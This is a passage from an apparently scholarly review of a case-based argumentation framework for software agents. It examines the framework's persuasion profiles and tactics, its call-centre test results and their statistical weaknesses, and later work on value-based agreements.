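The Valencia group never implemented this system. Water users often agree on transfers without recording the terms or the outcome, and privacy laws restrict access to the records that do exist. The group therefore worked out the dialogue by hand, as an illustration, and supplied each agent with convenient cases. The example shows that the parts can work together, but not that real water users' records would contain cases this useful.

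### When the records mislead

The drought dialogue assumes that the administrator knows the farmers' values. In an open system, an agent knows its own ranking of values and probably its group's, but is unlikely to know an opponent's. Heras Barberá replies that the agent can use the ranking of the opponent's group, if known, or infer one from experience with similar agents in the same role. She accepts that conclusions from past arguments then become less reliable, and in the call-centre tests the loss could be large. An agent could give the support factor less weight, but it would then lose much of the benefit of learning from earlier arguments.

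Old cases are another problem, as the group had warned in 2009. To limit the growth of the stores, an agent saves a new case only if it has nothing similar enough. If an argument differs only slightly from an existing case, the agent updates that case with the new attacks or attaches the new dialogue graph. If the problem, conclusion or outcome is different, the agent saves a new argument-case. Heras Barberá also recommends merging cases that agents use interchangeably and deleting outdated ones, but she gives no method for identifying which cases are outdated.

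In 2014, Heras and colleagues still acknowledged that their approach could leave agents storing too many cases, many of them obsolete. Every case has a creation date, but the support factor does not use it, so an argument accepted years ago counts as much as one accepted yesterday. Giving recent cases more weight would be a simple improvement, although an agent would also need to recognise when an old case still applied.

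Stored information may also be false, so the group wanted checks on trust and reputation. Heras Barberá proposes that agents check information before storing it and re-examine what they learned from an agent whose reputation has fallen. She also asks whether an agent should trust its own stored cases by default. But she leaves trust out of the framework and suggests adapting other researchers' methods.

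Argument-cases record who put each argument forward, so an agent could use them to find and remove a discredited agent's arguments. However, the support factor counts arguments from reliable and unreliable agents equally, so a group of dishonest agents could raise a bad solution's score by accepting one another's arguments for it.

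## Persuasion strategies, the call-centre tests and later applications

An agent can use the support factor to find which of its arguments has the best record, but it must also decide when to argue and when to give way. In *Case-based Argumentation Framework. Strategies*, Heras, Botti and Julián (2011) therefore give each agent a strategy that combines a profile, which is the agent's readiness to accept or challenge others' proposals, with a tactic, which is its rule for choosing among arguments. Heras Barberá, Jordán Prunera and colleagues (2013) later published case-based strategies of this kind in a journal article, *Case-Based strategies for argumentation dialogues in agent societies*.

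### Profiles and tactics

The group took five profiles from earlier work by Leila Amgoud and Simon Parsons:

- **Agreeable** agents accept any position that they had considered themselves, even if they ranked it below their own. They argue only to defend their position.
- **Disagreeable** agents accept a position only if it is the one they ranked first. They also argue only in defence. If they can't answer an argument, they accept it but still reject the position behind it.
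- **Open-minded** agents challenge positions that they had not considered, and adopt the position of an agent that beats them.
- **Argumentative** agents challenge every position that differs from their own, even one that they had considered.
- **Elephant's child** agents challenge everything, including positions identical to their own. The name presumably comes from Kipling's story about an elephant who asks too many questions. The group used these agents to overload the system with useless exchanges.

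Profiles matter mainly between equals, because every agent accepts arguments from anyone with power or authorisation over it.

Heras and colleagues seem to contradict themselves about what an argumentative agent does when it loses. They define it as an agent that, unlike an open-minded one, does not accept the winner's position, but when they report the tests, they write that it does. The two accounts are compatible if an argumentative agent adopts a position it has attacked unsuccessfully, but not the position of an agent that has attacked it and won. The group never states this, although it affects the results, since agents that never adopted a winner's position would find it much harder to agree.

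Each of the six tactics prioritises a different part of the support factor: persuasiveness degree (the persuasive tactic), support degree (maximise-support), risk degree (minimise-risk), attack degree (minimise-attack), efficiency degree (maximise-efficiency) and explanatory power (explanatory).

### Heuristics or game theory

These strategies are heuristics, or rules of thumb. The group considered game theory, which works out each participant's best move given what the others may do, but rejected it for practical reasons. A game-theoretic analysis needs a payoff for each outcome, and nobody had defined what a technician gains by winning a dialogue. Comparing every possible strategy also soon takes too much computation. Heras and colleagues object that game theory assumes complete knowledge of the available arguments, whereas their agents have private stores. Most game-theoretic work also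 ignores the content of arguments, so it can't use what agents know about the problem, past disputes or one another's roles.

However, unlike heuristics, game theory can guarantee honesty. In Iyad Rahwan and Kate Larson's approach, the designer chooses the rules of the dialogue so that no agent gains by lying or hiding an argument. Researchers have proved that such rules are possible, under a cautious standard for accepting arguments, if no agent's own arguments undermine one another, even indirectly. The objection about private knowledge is weak against this work, because agents couldn't hide arguments that everyone already knew.

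The Valencia group designed its tactics to help an agent gain an advantage over the others. It recognised the danger that agents would use their strategies to influence the outcome in favour of their own objectives, and expected good solutions only if they did not.

### The call-centre tests

The group tested its agents on the work of a call centre that provides technical support to companies and public bodies. The company running the centre already used a helpdesk program in which agents suggested solutions from past cases. The group added a module that let the agents argue about which solution was best, and tested it in simulations.

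The data came from 200 real tickets, or customer problems, that technicians had already solved. The group turned these into 48 domain-cases, preferring a small set of real data to a larger artificial one. Each setting had 48 runs, each with a different case as the problem. The agents' own stores contained random selections from the same 48 cases. A store of 5 to 15 cases counted as low knowledge, 20 to 30 as medium and 35 to 45 as high. If the agents could not agree in time, they chose the solution with the most support.

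To compare strategies, Heras and colleagues gave one agent, the initiator, an argumentative profile, twenty argument-cases and one of the six tactics. Its partners all had the same profile as one another and used no particular tactic. All the agents were operators of equal rank. Their values were random, but each agent knew the others' values. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in agreement when the agents had high knowledge:

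| Initiator's tactic | Agreeable partners | Disagreeable partners | Open-minded partners | Argumentative partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive | 63.89 | 36.11 | 47.78 | 82.22 |
| Maximise-support | 55.56 | 30.56 | 61.11 | 100 |
| Minimise-risk | 50.00 | 11.11 | 47.78 | 82.22 |
| Minimise-attack | 25.00 | 38.89 | 52.22 | 100 |
| Maximise-efficiency | 38.89 | 30.56 | 50.00 | 100 |
| Explanatory | 19.44 | 25.00 | 62.78 | 86.11 |

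With elephant's child partners, the figure was 0 per cent under every tactic. The pattern reversed at low knowledge, where elephant's child partners reached agreement in 66.67 per cent of runs under every tactic and the other partners never reached agreement.

Argumentative agents, the most combative of the ordinary profiles, agreed most often, probably because a dialogue ends in agreement only when one position is left. They keep attacking rival positions until most are gone, whereas agreeable and disagreeable agents do not challenge their rivals, so several positions can remain. But when elephant's child agents know a lot, they attack even positions that they could support themselves, and agents withdraw solutions that the group might have agreed on.

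No tactic was best with every kind of partner, so an initiator would need to know its partners' profiles to choose well. The group rates maximise-support as the best tactic overall, partly based on averages that do not match its own figures. With argumentative partners, this tactic scored 0, 47.22 and 100 per cent at low, medium and high knowledge. The mean is 49.07, but the summary table gives 66.67. The tactic still looks strong on the individual figures, although minimise-risk did slightly better at medium knowledge, with 50 per cent.

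The smaller differences between tactics may be noise. The group says it calculated 95 per cent confidence intervals, but the tables do not include them. The tactic also had limited influence on the initiator's choices. Agents weighted a solution's similarity and support factor according to how many domain-cases and argument-cases they had. With 35 to 45 domain-cases and 20 argument-cases, the support factor made up about a third of the score.

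A more serious problem is that the results cover only runs in which the initiator found and used relevant argument-cases. Heras and colleagues do not say how many runs qualified, but it can't always have been all 48, because 82.22 per cent, for example, is not a possible average for three rounds of 48 runs. The zeros at low knowledge may mean that no runs qualified, since the group reports finding no useful argument-cases there. In a broader test, groups of seven or nine arguing agents agreed more than 80 per cent of the time with only ten domain-cases each.

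### Whether arguing improved the solutions

Because a group can agree on the wrong repair, Heras Barberá compared the agents' solutions with those that technicians had originally recorded. She compared argumentation with two simpler methods, in which the group picked one of the proposed solutions at random or took the one that most agents proposed.

With all three methods, groups produced a solution, whether or not it was correct, for the same percentage of problems. Arguing made the solutions more accurate, especially when agents had few cases. She reports an improvement of more than 50 per cent over the other methods for groups of three agents with up to 25 domain-cases each, and for groups of seven or nine with up to 15.

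Navarro and colleagues give exact figures from a similar test with seven agents and no time limit. The first three columns below come from their results. The last column is a separate calculation of the chance that at least one agent already has the ticket being tested, assuming each agent's cases are drawn at random from all 48.

| Domain-cases per agent | Problems solved (%) | Solved correctly (%) | Chance that an agent has the ticket (%) |
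|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.58 | 60.42 | 53.7 |
| 10 | 87.50 | 83.33 | 80.5 |
| 15 | 97.92 | 93.75 | 92.7 |
| 20 | 97.87 | 95.74 | 97.7 |
| 25 | 100 | 100 | 99.4 |

The last two columns are very close. Heras Barberá's account of the tests does not mention removing the ticket under test from the agents' stores. If nobody removed it, the agents were often looking up an answer that one of them already had. Arguing would still have helped identify which agent had the right record, which could explain why it beat a majority vote. But looking up an answer is easier than solving a new problem, so the accuracy figures probably overstate how well the agents would do on new tickets.

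The agents' memory of past arguments, the more original part of the group's design, made little difference to accuracy. Heras Barberá gave seven agents twenty domain-cases each and increased their argument-cases from 0 to 18, but found no substantial effect, at least with these data. The gain came from exchanging arguments about past problems.

Argument-cases did affect who persuaded whom. When only the initiator had relevant argument-cases, agreement generally rose as the agents' knowledge grew. When all or most agents had them, they almost never agreed until each had 45 of the 48 domain-cases. Heras Barberá attributes this to the agents being equally persuasive. Remembering past disputes helps an agent if its opponents can't do the same, but may make it harder for a group to reach a decision if every agent does it.

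### Experts, managers and unknown values

The strategy tests left out differences of rank, so Heras Barberá ran separate tests with seven agents in different roles. In one, an expert joined six operators. The expert's store contained as many cases as possible of a single type of problem, and the expert had authorisation over the operators, so their attacks on its arguments failed. The group solved no more problems than before, but its solutions were more accurate. Jordán, Heras and Julián (2012) also report in *Argumentation Tool that Enables Agents to Argue* that including an expert improves the agreed solution.

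Argumentation did badly in the test with a manager. The manager had power over everyone, including an expert in the group, and had twice as many domain-cases as an operator, but they were randomly selected. Until the agents had about 20 domain-cases each, arguing solved fewer problems and produced more errors than a random choice or a majority vote. Accuracy was also considerably worse than in a group of equals with random knowledge. Jordán and colleagues' short paper includes managers among the roles but leaves out this result.

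A manager with more cases than any of its colleagues made the group perform worse because, when nobody could defeat its arguments, the group lost much of what the others knew. A manager with ten of the 48 cases has any given ticket about one time in five, whereas at least one of seven agents with five cases each has it more than half the time.

The group's defeat rule therefore helped when the higher-ranking agent had specialist knowledge and did harm when it merely had a higher position.

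Heras Barberá also tested what happens when agents do not know one another's values, as is likely in an open system. With 15 domain-cases each, agents that knew the others' values solved almost all the problems, while agents without this knowledge solved barely half. With 45 domain-cases, the uninformed agents still had an error rate of 5 per cent. She explains that they often relied on argument-cases from disputes that did not resemble the current one.

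Misleading argument-cases were therefore worse than none, since in the earlier test with 20 domain-cases, agents without any argument-cases solved as many problems as agents with 18.

### Deadlines, recommendations and shared values

Call centres often have to meet deadlines, but the original agents did not account for time. Navarro and colleagues changed them so that each agent first produces a position, then examines other positions and argues for as long as time allows. An agent that cannot produce a position in time stays out of the dialogue. Designers must limit the size of each case store, because searching more cases takes longer.

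Botti and his colleagues estimate that choosing a position takes on the order of n⁴m³ operations in the worst case, where n is the number of domain-cases and m the number of argument-cases. By their own description of the process, this is far too high. The steps run one after another, so their operations should be added, which gives about n² + nm². For 45 domain-cases and 18 argument-cases, ignoring constant factors, that is about 17,000 operations instead of 24 billion. An agent that relied on the higher estimate would refuse problems it had time to solve.

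In the tests, seven agents had 1,100 milliseconds to find a solution, slightly less than the 1,200 they normally needed even with very few cases. With the smallest stores of cases, the original agents solved 10.42 per cent of the problems in time and the new ones solved 50 per cent. With the largest stores, the original agents solved 52.08 per cent and the new ones 87.50 per cent. A missed deadline counted as an error. With the largest stores, the new agents made no other errors, so the time limit did not make the answers they gave less accurate.

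The group also worked on agents that argue about recommendations in social networks. Heras Barberá lists several papers on this from 2008 to 2010, some co-written with Botti. In the introduction to her thesis, she names a network of recommender agents as one of its two test cases, but she evaluated the framework on water rights and the call centre.

Heras has since returned to the problem of agents with different values, without Botti or Julián, in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026). The paper does not use arguments. It describes each agent by the weight it gives each value and by how well it thinks each option serves that value. Two people may both care about safety, for instance, but disagree about whether a private car is safer than car sharing. Each agent also sets a limit on how far it will move from its own views.

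The agents then adjust their views in steps, each moving towards the average view of the agents it is connected to, while a penalty pulls it back towards its original view. The penalty is larger for values that matter more to the agent. A one-point change in a safety rating carries a penalty of 6.25 units for an agent that gives safety a weight of 0.6, but about 2 for one that gives it 0.3. Agents disconnect from one another when an agreement would exceed their limits, so the population can divide into groups with separate agreements.

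Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues applied the method to data from a public consultation and a European survey of values. They report that individuals did substantially better than under existing methods, which look for one agreement for everyone. This is partly expected, because their measure gives higher scores for staying close to a person's original views, and a small group of similar people can stay closer than a whole population can. The method suits decisions that different groups can make separately, but it is less useful when everyone has to share one outcome. Unless the two farmers in the water dispute were willing to concede a great deal, it would probably put them in separate groups without deciding who got the water.
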